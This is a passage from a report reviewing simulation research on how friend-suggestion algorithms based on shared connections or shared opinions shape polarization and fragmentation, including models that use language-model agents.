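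Comparing a network before and after a recommender's launch can be even worse, because the network would have changed anyway. Such a comparison roughly doubled the apparent effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering, a measure of how many of a person's friends are friends with each other. For the similarity recommender, it showed a fall in clustering when the recommender had caused a rise.

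## Suggestions by shared connections when opinions can change

Unlike the fixed groups in the previous section, opinions can change because friends influence them. A user who gains a friend with different views may drift towards those views, which then affects which friends the user keeps and whom a recommender that compares opinions would suggest next. A recommender that ignores opinions also affects its own later suggestions, because every link it adds changes the counts of shared friends it uses to make them.

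*A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) shows how quickly such a loop can make a recommender out of date. The simulated service suggests posts, and readers may follow the people who wrote them. When the researchers stopped retraining the model, its accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.71 within 50 steps. The scale is the same as in VK's tests, where random guessing scores 0.5.

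Researchers mostly study these loops with simulations that alternate between updating links and updating opinions. The results depend heavily on the rule they choose for each kind of update.

### Relinking to people who agree

In the older explanation, users cause the division themselves by swapping friends who disagree with them for people who agree. The physicists Petter Holme and Mark Newman published an influential model of this in 2006. At each step, the model picks a person at random. With a fixed probability, that person moves one of their links to someone who already shares their opinion. Otherwise, they adopt the opinion of a randomly chosen friend.

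The outcome depends on whether people more often copy a friend's opinion or relink to someone who shares their own. Suppose a supporter of the new stadium has three friends who also support it and one who opposes it. Adopting the opponent's view would end one disagreement and start three, while replacing the opponent with another supporter would end one and start none. Copying therefore keeps opinions spreading through the network until most people agree, whereas relinking removes the links between people who disagree, through which opinions could spread. Above a threshold probability of relinking, these links run out while several opinions are still widely held, and the network splits into like-minded groups with no links between them.

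*On the Inevitability of Online Echo Chambers* (2019) reaches a similar result with a model of users who share information, influence each other and unfriend people. Even minimal influence and unfriending quickly split the users into separate communities of people who agreed. If this explanation is right, users would still divide even if a platform turned off its friend suggestions.

This mechanism requires people to notice their friends' opinions and mind them enough to end the connection. The follow-back experiments show that users prefer to accept people from their own party, but accepting a stranger is a different decision from dropping a friend. In 2021, Bhalla and colleagues combined friend-of-friend suggestions with a tendency to drop people who disagree. According to *Towards Consensus* (2022), they found that both were critical to the rise in polarization. That left open whether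 suggestions could divide a population that doesn't mind disagreement.

### How friends pull on an opinion

Answering that requires a rule for opinions that tends towards agreement when people mix freely. Otherwise any division might come from the rule and not from the suggestions. Many recent models use one that Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2020 to study echo chambers. In the step-by-step form that Dantas Franco and colleagues use, a user's next opinion is:

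x(i, next) = γ × x(i) + K × [ average of tanh(α × x(j)) over i's friends j ]

Opinions can be any positive or negative number, and 0 is neutral. The first term makes opinions fade. With γ = 0.99, the opinion of a user whom nobody influences shrinks by 1% at each step and halves in about 69 steps. This suits a topic that people care about only while others are talking about it.

The second term is social influence, and K sets its strength, here 0.1. The function tanh turns a friend's opinion into a pull between −1 and +1, and α controls how quickly the pull nears its limit as opinions become more extreme. With α = 0.3, a friend at +1 has a pull of 0.29, a friend at +3 has 0.72 and a friend at +10 has 0.995. Raising α makes mild opinions count for more, so modellers use it to represent how controversial an issue is.

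Suppose a user is at +2 and has four friends at +3, +1, 0 and −2. The average pull is 0.12, so the user's next opinion is 1.98 + 0.012, or 1.99, a slow drift towards neutral. If a second friend at +3 replaces the friend at −2, the average pull rises to 0.43 and the next opinion is 2.02, so the user drifts away from neutral instead.

The rule leads to consensus in two situations. If α is below (1 − γ) / K, which is 0.1 with these values, opinions fade faster than friends' influence can sustain them, and everyone ends up neutral however the links change. If α is above that level, neutrality is unstable because a small lean among a user's friends is enough to sustain a lean in the user, and a well-mixed population settles on one side together. With α = 0.3, it ends up at +9.95 or −9.95, close to the extremes the rule allows, depending on the starting opinions and chance.

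Dantas Franco and colleagues state that, with these values, any connected network that stays fixed or rewires at random reaches such a consensus. They conclude that any lasting disagreement in their simulations must come from the way the recommender changes the network. The claim is right for well-mixed networks but too strong for fixed ones that are already divided. Suppose that half the population is at +x and the other half at −x, and that everyone has a share m of their friends in the opposing camp. The two camps stay where they are if:

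x = [ K / (1 − γ) ] × (1 − 2m) × tanh(α × x)

If 20% of friendships are between the two camps, the camps can stay at +5.6 and −5.6 indefinitely. If 30% are, the equation still has a solution at about +2.6 and −2.6, but any small push tips both camps to the same side. The split becomes unstable at about 27%.

So a recommender can make the disagreement between two camps last by pushing the share of crossing friendships below roughly a quarter, even if some ties remain. Those remaining ties hold the camps at 5.6 instead of 9.95.

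### Echo chambers that nobody chose

Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, examined whether suggestions that ignore opinions can divide people in this way. Their simulated users tend to link to people with whom they already share many friends, while friends influence one another's opinions. Dantas Franco and colleagues, whose own recommender mixes two signals, recover this model when they give opinion similarity no weight. In their notation, the probability that user i receives user j as a suggestion is:

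S(i, j) = [ CN(i, j) × (1 − 2ε) + ε ]^η / Σ [ CN(i, k) × (1 − 2ε) + ε ]^η, added up over every user k who is not yet i's friend

CN is the number of common neighbours, and the exponent η is the similarity strength for structure. As in the formula for opinions, ε adds a little randomness. The user always accepts the suggestion and drops one old friend at random. Modellers justify the drop by noting that people have limited attention and keep up with only a few contacts.

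For three candidates who share one, two and four friends with the user, and with ε small enough to ignore, the chances are:

| Similarity strength η | Shares 1 friend | Shares 2 friends | Shares 4 friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| 3 | 1% | 11% | 88% |

The strength η also controls how often a stranger is suggested. If ε is 0.01 and η is 1, a stranger has about a hundredth of the chance of someone with one shared friend, but there are many strangers, and 1,000 of them together have the same chance as ten people with one shared friend. At η = 2, the same 1,000 strangers together have only a tenth of the chance of one such person, which almost removes the main way for users to meet people outside their circle.

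Santos and colleagues found that opinions polarize when suggestions favor people who share many friends. They call the result "inadvertent echo chambers" because no user in the model tries to avoid disagreement. In a University of Amsterdam summary, they explain that these suggestions create tight-knit communities, and that diverging opinions can persist when communities are isolated.

A cluster can start by chance, because some people in any network happen to have friends in common. Suggestions link these people to each other, which gives them more friends in common, while random drops slowly remove their links to everybody else. Within the cluster, the opinion rule pulls everyone to the same side. Another cluster that started with a different mix of opinions may settle on the other side.

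Abebe and colleagues prove that closing triangles makes a homophilous network more mixed. Their theorem corresponds to η = 1, because picking open triangles at random makes a person with four shared friends four times as likely to be picked as a person with one. Santos and colleagues allow a stronger preference for people with many shared friends.

A simplified calculation shows how much the strength matters. Take two equal camps again, with a share m of each person's friendships crossing between them, and suppose that every candidate shares the average number of friends for their camp. The chance that a suggestion crosses the divide is:

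[ 2m(1 − m) ]^η / ( [ 2m(1 − m) ]^η + [ m² + (1 − m)² ]^η )

| Friendships that already cross | Suggestions that cross, η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 32% | 18% | 9% |
| 30% | 42% | 34% | 28% |
| 40% | 48% | 46% | 44% |

Because each new friend replaces a randomly chosen old one, the share of crossing friendships moves towards the figure in the table. At η = 1 that figure is always higher than the current share, so the camps mix. At η = 2 and η = 3 the effect depends on the network's starting share of crossing friendships. The camps mix if that share is above about 23% at η = 2 or about 33% at η = 3, and separate further if it is below.

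The calculation starts with two existing camps and leaves out the small clusters that arise by chance and can grow into camps in the simulations. However, it is consistent with a result from the mixed model, in which recommenders that relied mainly on shared connections polarized opinions only at strengths above 1.

How far the finding applies to real services depends on their value of η, which nobody outside the companies knows. According to the University of Amsterdam's summary, Santos and colleagues think current systems probably suggest people who already share many friends with the user. Facebook and VK draw candidates from friends of friends, which supports this view. But Facebook lists the proportion of mutual friends as one signal among dozens, and counting shared contacts failed to reproduce X's suggestions. The model also assumes that users accept every suggestion, whereas people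 on real platforms ignore most of them.

### When some people move away from their opponents

In the cases described so far, contact with an opponent always draws people closer. Santos and colleagues also studied populations in which some users converge with people from the other side and others move further away. They found that linking structurally dissimilar users, who share few or no friends, moderated opinions even in these populations.

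The opinion rule suggests one reason. Suppose two users at +2 each have four friends at +3, and two of each user's friends are replaced by opponents at −3. The first user converges toward friends and opponents alike, so the pulls now cancel out and the user's next opinion falls to 1.98 instead of rising to 2.05. Opponents repel the second user as strongly as allies attract them, so that user's next opinion is 2.05 with or without the swap. The swap therefore moderates the first user without making the second any more extreme than the original friends would. As converging users become milder, repelled users also have less extreme friends to react to.

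The result is about mixed populations and doesn't show what would happen if nearly everyone moved away from their opponents. The calculation would also change if opponents repelled each other more strongly than allies attracted each other.

### Friends of friends who also agree

Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, used Holme and Newman's approach to compare two ways of relinking. Their model has 100 users, split evenly between two opinions, with about four friends each in most of the reported runs. At each step, one user either copies a random friend's opinion or moves a link to a person who shares their own. Under the free rule, that person can be anyone in the network. Under the local rule, which stands in for "people you may know", the person must also be a friend of a friend, and nothing happens if no such person exists. The researchers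 varied the probability of relinking, ran each setting 500 times, and stopped each run when opinions no longer changed.

With frequent free relinking, the network split into two groups of almost equal size. Local relinking broke it into many small groups and left many users with no friends. These groups typically had about eight people in starting networks where friends' friends already tended to know each other, and around 18 and 37 in the two less clustered types. Most people stayed connected under free relinking until the relinking rate passed a sharp threshold, whereas under local relinking the largest group shrank gradually and small groups broke away even when relinking was rare.

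The difference arises because local relinking offers users only friends of friends. Once a group has broken off, all its members' friends of friends are inside it, so local relinking can never reconnect it. A user who loses their last friend has no friends of friends and appears in nobody else's pool, so they stay isolated. Under the free rule, a like-minded person elsewhere can still link to them, and fragments with the same opinion merge. In the model that Dantas Franco and colleagues derive from Santos and colleagues' rule, reconnection remains possible because ε gives strangers a small chance of being suggested.

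Fragmentation also preserves disagreement. Veider and colleagues measure the gap between the two camps' shares of the population, which they call magnetization. It is 0 for an even split, 0.6 for a split of 80 to 20, and 1 when everyone agrees. They count a network as polarized if both opinions survive and most friends agree, and as most polarized when the gap is 0 and all friends agree. Local relinking reduced the gap, probably because groups broke away before one opinion could win. They write in their conclusion that local relinking led to higher magnetization, but this contradicts their results and their definition, so the results are more reliable.

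Veider and colleagues attribute the shattering to recommendations of friends of friends, but their local rule also requires the new friend to have the same opinion. Comparing it with the free rule therefore isolates the effect of limiting like-minded choices to friends of friends, rather than the effect of suggesting people by shared connections alone, which Santos and colleagues studied. The local rule also requires only one shared friend and gives no preference to people who share more.

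In a further test, the researchers lowered the probability that the new friend agrees from 100% to 90%, 70% and 50%. Local relinking still produced more echo chambers, defined as separate groups of at least two people with a single opinion, than free relinking. It also isolated more users than before. However, even the 50% setting takes opinion into account. If 90% of a user's friends of friends agree with the user, a rule that ignored opinion would pick someone who agrees 90% of the time, while the 50% setting forces an even mix. Local relinking still divided people more under this mix, which is some evidence that restricting new links to friends of friends matters in itself.

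The small scale probably exaggerates the effect. Tests with 200 and 400 users gave similar results, but networks with more friends per person produced fewer echo chambers. Someone with 300 friends is much less likely to lose them all than someone with four.

### How sorted the network already is

Simulations of this kind often give conflicting results, so *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems and polarization, finds no uniform relationship between the two. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) traced part of the variation to the network the recommender starts from in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*.

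The study simulated networks of 400 users and about 5,500 follows, varying how far users initially shared their own community's opinion and how separate the communities initially were. It ran 500 simulations for each combination, both with and without a recommender. Three of the recommenders use only the network: a version of the Jaccard index for one-way follows, personalised PageRank, and SALSA, the method behind Twitter's two columns. A fourth favours people with similar opinions. Each new follow replaced a randomly chosen old one.

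The study used two models of persuasion to check that the results did not depend on one theory. In the bounded confidence model, opinions run from 0 to 1, and a user moves a fifth of the way towards another's opinion, but only if the two are less than 0.2 apart. Someone at 0.5 who meets someone at 0.6 moves to 0.52, but ignores someone at 0.8. In the other model, users try to answer a question that has a true answer, such as whether a new drug works better than the old one. Users who believe the new drug is better test it, and everyone updates their beliefs from the results that the people they follow report.

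Cinus and colleagues measured echo chambers by the correlation between each user's opinion and the average opinion of the accounts that user follows. The correlation is 1 when everyone follows only people who agree with them. Every recommender strengthened echo chambers when at least half of the initial links joined like-minded people and the communities were well connected to each other. When the initial links didn't favour agreement, the effect was very small and sometimes reversed. When the communities were already sharply separate, echo chambers had little room to grow, and personalised PageRank and SALSA, which can suggest more distant people, sometimes weakened them.

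Recommenders therefore amplified an existing lean, as in the calculation with two camps. The condition also helps reconcile the models, because a recommender can divide a network most when it is sorted by opinion but not yet split.

Another measure compares how often a random walk along follow links stays on one side of the opinion divide with how often it crosses. Cinus and colleagues call this polarization, though it is closer to what this report calls segregation. Methods that suggest people by shared connections can have opposite effects on this measure. Personalised PageRank and SALSA increased the separation from almost every starting condition, while the Jaccard index slightly reduced it except in networks that were already polarized. The researchers suspect that the random walks used by PageRank and SALSA favour candidates from anywhere in the user's own community, which deepens the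 boundaries around it, whereas the Jaccard index looks only at immediate contacts.

The table shows how much the echo-chamber correlation changes after adding personalised PageRank, for each of the two models of persuasion. In the last column, users are more likely to drop accounts whose opinions are far from their own, instead of dropping accounts at random.

| Starting network | Change when users drop accounts at random | Change when users tend to drop those who disagree |
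|---|---|---|
| Opinions mostly unsorted, communities well connected | −0.04 and −0.03 | +0.38 and +0.64 |
| Opinions sorted, communities well connected | +0.02 and +0.08 | +0.42 and +0.76 |
| Opinions mostly unsorted, communities separate | −0.04 and −0.02 | +0.23 and +0.39 |
| Opinions sorted, communities separate | −0.01 and 0.00 | +0.04 and +0.08 |

When users drop connections at random, the echo chamber measure rises by at most 0.08, on a scale where 1 is a perfect echo chamber. When they drop people they disagree with, the increase is many times larger, and it appears even in networks that had no lean to amplify. In this model, users' reluctance to stay connected to people they disagree with, the mechanism in the older explanation, can therefore strengthen echo chambers far more than the recommender does.

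One weakness of the comparison is that users in the runs without a recommender never gain or drop a link. The suggestions might look less divisive compared with runs in which users still find friends on their own.

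## Weighing the two signals in one model

Dantas Franco and colleagues built a model to study what happens when a service uses both signals, which comparing single-signal recommenders does not show. The model adds a setting for how much each signal counts. Its simulated users follow the opinion rule with fading and social influence, accept every suggestion, and drop one old friend at random for each new one.

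### One suggestion from two lists

The recommender uses the two formulas given in earlier sections: S(i, j), based on shared friends with strength η, and H(i, j), based on the distance between opinions with strength β. Both include the noise ε. Each formula gives a list of probabilities for everyone who is not yet a friend of user i, and the recommender mixes the two lists:

P(i, j) = ρ × H(i, j) + (1 − ρ) × S(i, j)

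The opinion weight ρ runs from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0, the recommender ignores opinions and is the same as the one in the 2021 paper *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization*. At ρ = 1, it ignores shared friends.

In a new example, Ana could receive any of three people as a suggestion. Ben shares four friends with her, but his opinion is a full point from hers. Caro shares one friend and is 0.1 away. Dan shares none and is 0.2 away. With both strengths at 1 and ε at 0.01, the probabilities are:

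| Candidate | Structural list | Opinion list | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Caro | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Dan | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Because the formula adds the two probabilities, the recommender in effect flips a weighted coin to choose a list, then draws a name from that list alone. Someone who does well on only one list can therefore still be a likely suggestion. If both strengths rise to 3, Ben's probability on the opinion list falls to 0.1%, yet at ρ = 0.5 he remains the most likely suggestion, at 49%. A recommender that multiplied the scores would suggest him only about 8% of the time. So at ρ = 0.5, the recommender ignores opinion in half of its suggestions, however heavily it weighs opinion in the other half.

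### Three kinds of outcome

At each step of the simulation, every user in turn receives one suggestion and swaps one friend. Then everyone updates their opinion at the same moment. Opinions start at random positions, and each reported result averages 50 runs. Dantas Franco and colleagues first kept the two strengths equal and varied them together with ρ. They illustrate the outcomes with three typical runs:

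| Settings | Opinions at the end | Network at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both strengths 0.5, ρ = 0.5 | Everyone on the same side, which is equally likely to be either | One connected network |
| Both strengths 3, ρ = 0.75 | Two opposed camps, with the overall average near neutral | Two separate parts of about the same size |
| Both strengths 3, ρ = 0.25 | Both sides survive, but the average leans one way | One tightly linked majority and many small opposing groups |

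With the chosen values, a population that agrees settles near +9.95 or −9.95, close to the most extreme opinions the rule permits, so the agreement in the first row does not indicate moderation.

Polarization is highest when opinion dominates, but this is partly a matter of group sizes. In the supplement to the paper, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues show that for two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ that agree internally, in a population of N:

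polarization = (gap between the two groups' opinions) × √(n₁ × n₂) / N

For groups at +9.95 and −9.95, polarization is 9.95 if the split is even and 7.96 if it is 80 to 20. Radicalization, the average distance from neutral, is 9.95 in both cases. Relying on shared friends can thus produce a lower polarization score without anyone holding a milder view. (The supplement also describes radicalization as double the polarization when the groups are equal, but by its own formulas the two are the same.)

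Fragmentation also depends on ρ. When ρ is above 0.5, strong recommenders usually leave the network in two separate parts. When ρ is below 0.5, they leave it in many parts, with the most at ρ = 0 and a smaller peak at an intermediate value.

### Why shared friends hold a network together for longer

Camps appear at strengths near 1 when shared opinions dominate, but consensus lasts until the strengths are clearly above 1 when shared friends dominate. One reason is that friends of friends are more mixed than friends, as Abebe and colleagues proved, so suggestions based on shared friends keep replacing lost links between the camps. Suggestions based on shared opinions don't, because they compare people directly.

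Another reason is that equal exponents do not make the two scores equally selective. Suppose two camps hold opinions near +5 and −5, members of the same camp differ by about 0.5, and 20% of friendships cross between the camps. Opponents are about 20 times as far apart in opinion as allies, so at β = 1 only about 5% of opinion-based suggestions are opponents. Allies share only about twice as many friends as opponents do, so at η = 1 about 32% of structural suggestions are opponents. The structural exponent η would have to be about 4 to be as selective as an opinion exponent of β = 1. Some of the resilience that Dantas Franco and colleagues attribute to shared friends therefore comes from setting η equal to β.

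When a structural recommender does break the network, it produces more pieces than an opinion recommender because a cluster that breaks away can rarely reconnect, even to people who share its view. Local relinking produces more pieces for the same reason in the model by Veider and colleagues. The noise makes reconnection possible, but at η = 3 and ε = 0.01 a stranger is about a millionth as likely to be recommended as someone with one shared friend. An opinion recommender can match any two people who agree, so stray groups merge until only two camps remain.

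Structural suggestions favour one side, probably because the network stays connected for longer, which gives social influence time to pull most people in one direction. Clusters that detach early keep the opinion they had and remain as small pockets of opposition.

### A weak structural signal

Random suggestions would lower polarization, but Dantas Franco and colleagues assume that platforms will not give up strong matching, since none would adopt a recommender that ignores whom its users know and what they like. So they set the opinion strength high, at β = 4, and looked for structural settings that would limit polarization.

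They found the least radicalization when ρ was between about 0.5 and 0.75 and η was below 1, with the lowest values at η below 0.4. In that range, the network has two connected camps of similar size, whose members hold milder opinions. When ρ is lower, the whole population moves to one extreme. When ρ is higher, the camps become disconnected and each becomes more extreme.

A simplified calculation with two equal camps reproduces this pattern. At β = 4, opinion suggestions almost never cross between the camps, so only the structural ones can. Since each new friend replaces a randomly chosen old one, the share m of friendships that cross settles where:

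m = (1 − ρ) × c(m)

Here c(m), which depends on η, is the share of structural suggestions that cross between the two camps. The opinion rule then determines how extreme the camps become. Each table cell shows the share of crossing friendships, followed by the camps' distance from neutral.

| Opinion weight ρ | η = 0 (random introductions) | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38%, all on one side at 9.95 | 36%, all on one side at 9.95 | 33%, all on one side at 9.95 |
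| 0.5 | 25%, camps at 4.3 | 21%, camps at 5.5 | 0%, camps at 9.95 |
| 0.75 | 13%, camps at 7.3 | 7%, camps at 8.5 | 0%, camps at 9.95 |
| 0.9 | 5%, camps at 8.9 | 1.5%, camps at 9.6 | 0%, camps at 9.95 |

Radicalization is high when either few or many friendships cross between camps. When few do, people hear mainly from their own camp. When more than about 27% do, one camp wins and everyone joins it at the extreme. Opinions are mildest just below that point, where each camp still exists but hears as much from its opponents as it can without collapsing.

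The calculation also shows why the structural signal has to be weak. At η = 1, when few friendships cross between the camps, structural suggestions cross only about twice as often as friendships do. If at least half of all suggestions come from the opinion list, too few suggestions cross to replace the crossing friendships that users drop, and crossing friendships disappear. At η = 0.5, the ratio grows as the camps drift apart. When only 1% of friendships cross, 12% of structural suggestions do, so the number of crossing friendships recovers.

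In their supplement, Dantas Franco and colleagues do a related calculation and also find a threshold at a strength of 1, above which links between the groups disappear for any value of ρ. They adapt equations by Asikainen and colleagues but assume that preference for one's own group does not affect friendships that form through a shared friend. Abebe and colleagues' theorem relies on the same assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed.

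### How close to random is "weak"?

In the settings that work best, a structural signal does little of what people expect of a "people you may know" feature. Suppose a user has 90 possible new friends, of whom 60 share no friends with the user, 25 share one and 5 share four. With ε at 0.01, the structural list divides its suggestions like this:

| Structural strength η | No shared friends | One | Four |
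|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 28% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 58% | 20% |
| 1 | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| 2 | 0% | 24% | 76% |

At η = 0.2, more than four in ten structural suggestions are strangers. One could therefore restate the main finding as "a service that matches people strictly by opinion can limit the damage by making a quarter to a half of its suggestions nearly random introductions, with a slight tilt towards people with a friend in common". This weakens the claim that structural similarity can keep suggestions useful, because much of the benefit comes from the suggestions least like those of a real service.

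Further simulations in the supplement gave similar results. When ρ was above about 0.65, radicalization was lowest at negative values of η, where the recommender prefers people who share fewer friends with the user. Dantas Franco and colleagues therefore acknowledge that useful suggestions through shared friends do not always reduce extremism when matching by opinion is strong. At ρ = 0.65, radicalization had a minimum at a non-negative η for opinion strengths of 2, 3 and 5, but no clear minimum for a strength of 1. It also had a minimum at ρ = 0.25 and η of about 2, but the network was no longer fully connected at that point.

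The noise matters more here than their checks can show. They found that changing ε from 0.0001 to 0.01 made almost no difference when both strengths were 2, and that only ε = 0.1 altered the outcome. But at a strength of 2, strangers rarely appear whether ε is 0.0001 or 0.01. In the example with 90 candidates and η = 0.4, strangers receive 22% of structural suggestions when ε is 0.01 and only 4% when it is 0.0001. Varying the noise at low values of η would show how much of the main finding still holds.

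### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that users accept every suggestion matters most. Suppose instead that they accept suggested allies three times as readily as suggested opponents, roughly the preference in the Twitter experiment. In the setting that gave the mildest opinions in the earlier table, ρ = 0.5 with random introductions, a quarter of the suggestions still cross the divide, but only 10% of the accepted ones do, and the camps settle at 7.9 instead of 4.3. In this version of the calculation, opinions are mildest at ρ = 0, because users' preference for allies replaces the sorting that the opinion list provided before. A platform that copied the weights from the original model would add a second round of sorting to the one users already do themselves.

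The random deletion of old friends affects the results similarly. If users accepted everybody but dropped opponents three times as readily as allies, the share of friendships between the camps would also fall to 10%. Cinus and colleagues' simulations likewise showed that selective dropping can matter far more than the recommender. Deletion also makes complete fragmentation possible. On a service where people add friends for years and rarely remove any, old links between the camps remain, although users may stop seeing posts from those friends.

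Users in the model also replace friends unusually quickly. Each user replaces one friend at every step, while an opinion that nobody influences takes about 69 steps to halve. Real friendships often outlast interest in a political issue. Replacing friends more slowly would give them more time to influence one another before the network separates them.

Dantas Franco and colleagues say that their findings depend on the opinion rule they chose, under which agreement makes people more extreme. On an issue where people compromised instead, every extra link between camps would make opinions milder, and no intermediate value of ρ would be best. The recommended mixture therefore applies to issues on which a united population would hold radical opinions.

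Users in the model hold an opinion on only one topic, so ranking by shared opinion always divides them along the same line. Real people may agree with a neighbour about a stadium and disagree about taxes. Matching them on one subject would then connect people who disagree on another, unless their views on all subjects follow party lines. The model may therefore overstate how much these recommendations divide people. It may also understate the division, because a service that infers a general left–right position could separate people on many subjects at once.

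The paper analyses no data from any platform. Its opinion parameters come from earlier theoretical work, and checks with 300 users instead of 100 gave similar patterns. Nobody has measured ρ, η or β for a real service, but an engineer could estimate them from a record of which candidates a system chose, together with the candidates' shared friends and estimated opinions. Without such estimates, nobody can use the model to tell which of the three outcomes an existing service is closest to.

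### The same signals applied to posts

People also find new accounts through recommended posts. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) compares the two signals in a model of that process. The model has 500 users, who each follow about 15 others and hold opinions between −1 and +1. Users see posts from the accounts they follow and ten recommended posts, and their opinions move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion. Sometimes they unfollow someone who disagrees with them and follow whoever wrote a recommended post they agree with.

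One recommender chose the latest posts by people who shared the most contacts with the user, and the other chose posts with opinions closest to the user's. Across 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs of each, the population ended either in consensus or in separate camps under both recommenders. But when users changed their opinions and their contacts at similar speeds, recommendations based on opinion tended to separate the network before opinions had moved far apart, while recommendations based on shared contacts more often let opinions diverge first.

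When opinions changed slowly, users had time to rearrange their contacts, so they could separate into like-minded groups while their views were still fairly close. Without reposts, populations that separated early nearly always reached consensus in the end, but with reposts many remained divided.

The order matters for a service that combines the signals, since a measure of polarization would miss the early separation. Opinion-based recommendations did have an advantage among the populations that reached consensus, where they tended to avoid a temporary period of high polarization on the way.

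Zhao and colleagues' results apply less to recommending people than their labels imply. In their model, users follow a new account only if they agree with the post they saw, so even the structure-based recommender is combined with an opinion filter. This is closer to a model in which users reject every suggested account they disagree with than to one in which they accept every suggestion.

### Agents that read and write posts

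All these models represent an opinion as a number and calculate influence with a formula. Some researchers now replace the formula with a large language model that simulates each user, writes posts and determines how other people's posts change that user's view.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues used this approach to compare structural suggestions with suggestions that combine structure and opinion. Their simulated network has 100 users with an average of five friends each. The program gives the language model a description of a user's stubbornness and current view, which comes from a list running from "as strongly against as you can be" to "as strongly in favor as you can be". At each of 200 steps, one user writes a short post, and each friend reads it and picks a view from the same list. The main topic is remote work.

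Before the first step, the recommender adds 200 friendships to the existing 250. In one version it picks the pairs with the highest Jaccard index. In another it uses the form of personalised PageRank that favours links between like-minded people. In two further versions the friendships stay the same and the recommender instead shows each post to four extra readers, so posts reach about as many readers as they do with the added friendships.

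All four versions ended with more polarization than a network with no recommendations. Polarization is the variance of opinions, on a scale where two equal camps at opposite ends would score about 1. The increase was smallest for new friendships chosen by the Jaccard index, at 0.05, and largest for extra readers chosen by the opinion-weighted method, at 0.12. But a recommender that adds friends also makes people read more posts. To separate the two effects, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each simulation when its users had read as many posts as users in the simulation without recommendations, which took an average of 113 steps instead of 200.

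| Recommendation, with exposure matched | Polarization | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| New friends, by structure | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| New friends, by structure and opinion | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Extra readers, by structure | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Extra readers, by structure and opinion | 0.72 | 0.87 |

For new friendships, adding opinion to structure changed the figure by 0.01. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.15, and there were only ten runs, so the experiment could not detect a small difference between the methods. The differences between each of these methods and no recommendation were also small compared with the variation between runs. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found the unmatched increases in polarization statistically significant, but they report no significance test for the matched figures.

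The two kinds of friend suggestion should perform similarly here. The simulation gives each community its own average opinion at the start, so friends of friends already tend to agree. The opinion-weighted walk also matches people by opinion only mildly, since it can reach opponents through moderates. Finally, the recommender acts only once and never removes a friendship or makes new suggestions as opinions change, so the feedback that breaks networks apart in Dantas Franco and colleagues' model cannot start. The near tie therefore doesn't test their prediction.

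Adding a very large number of links sometimes produced less polarization than adding a moderate number, probably because the recommender ran out of like-minded pairs and began to connect people who disagreed.

### What the language model brings with it

Language-model agents respond to things that a formula leaves out, such as tone. In one test, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues showed agents two versions of the same argument for remote work, one of which ended with a dismissive remark about anyone who disagreed. Of the agents who opposed the argument, 53% moved towards the writer's view after reading the neutral version, compared with 27% after reading the dismissive one.

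The agents also have their own biases. Depending on the model, between 18% and 23% became more extreme after reading a milder post from their own side, and 27% to 40% moved further away from the other side after reading one of its posts. The instructions given to the models describe reinforcement and pushback as possible responses, so the simulation partly builds in the polarization it measures, though such reactions might be realistic. In other simulations, according to the survey of earlier work in *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), networks of language-model agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias.

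Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, left out friend suggestions altogether. They gave 500 agents profiles based on respondents to an American election survey and let them post, repost and follow each other for 10,000 steps. Each agent saw five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from accounts it did not. In five runs, the agents' follows split sharply by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index:

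E–I = (links between parties − links within parties) / all links

The index runs from −1, when every link is within a party, to +1, when every link is between parties. Its average of −0.84 means about 8% of follows crossed party lines. If people behave like these agents, a network can become highly segregated even without a recommender that matches people by either signal.

The service did use an algorithm, which chose half of the posts each agent saw by popularity. When Larooij and Törnberg showed recent posts instead, follower numbers became much more equal, but the party split did not shrink. Neither showing agents more posts from the other party nor hiding biographies when agents decided whom to follow changed much. The most effective of six changes, promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning, moved the index only to −0.74, which means about 13% of follows crossed party lines.

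The simulation may exaggerate the split. Agents choose whom to follow based on short profiles and posts about the news, and a language model may play a partisan more consistently than a person would. Larooij and Törnberg warn that the models are black boxes that may have social biases, and that such simulations are harder to check against real data than conventional ones. They found similar patterns with two other language models, which makes it less likely that one model's quirks caused the result, but all three may still share a bias. Veider and colleagues consider language models poorly suited to isolating what causes opinions to change, because their training does not reliably reproduce human decisions, and prefer simple rules that a reader can inspect.

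Repeating a simulation can show that its result is stable, but testing whether people would behave the same way requires a comparison with human subjects. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a successful re-run of an earlier study, in which agents who mostly saw similar views formed echo chambers. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that includes researchers at Meta, compares simulated and human behavior. The team simulated 13,835 agents who saw more verified news. The agents' engagement with news changed in the same direction as that of participants in a comparable human experiment, and by a similar amount for the same increase in exposure. Reading a news post, however, is much simpler than accepting a friend with opposing views and being influenced by them over several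 months.

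## Evidence from live platforms

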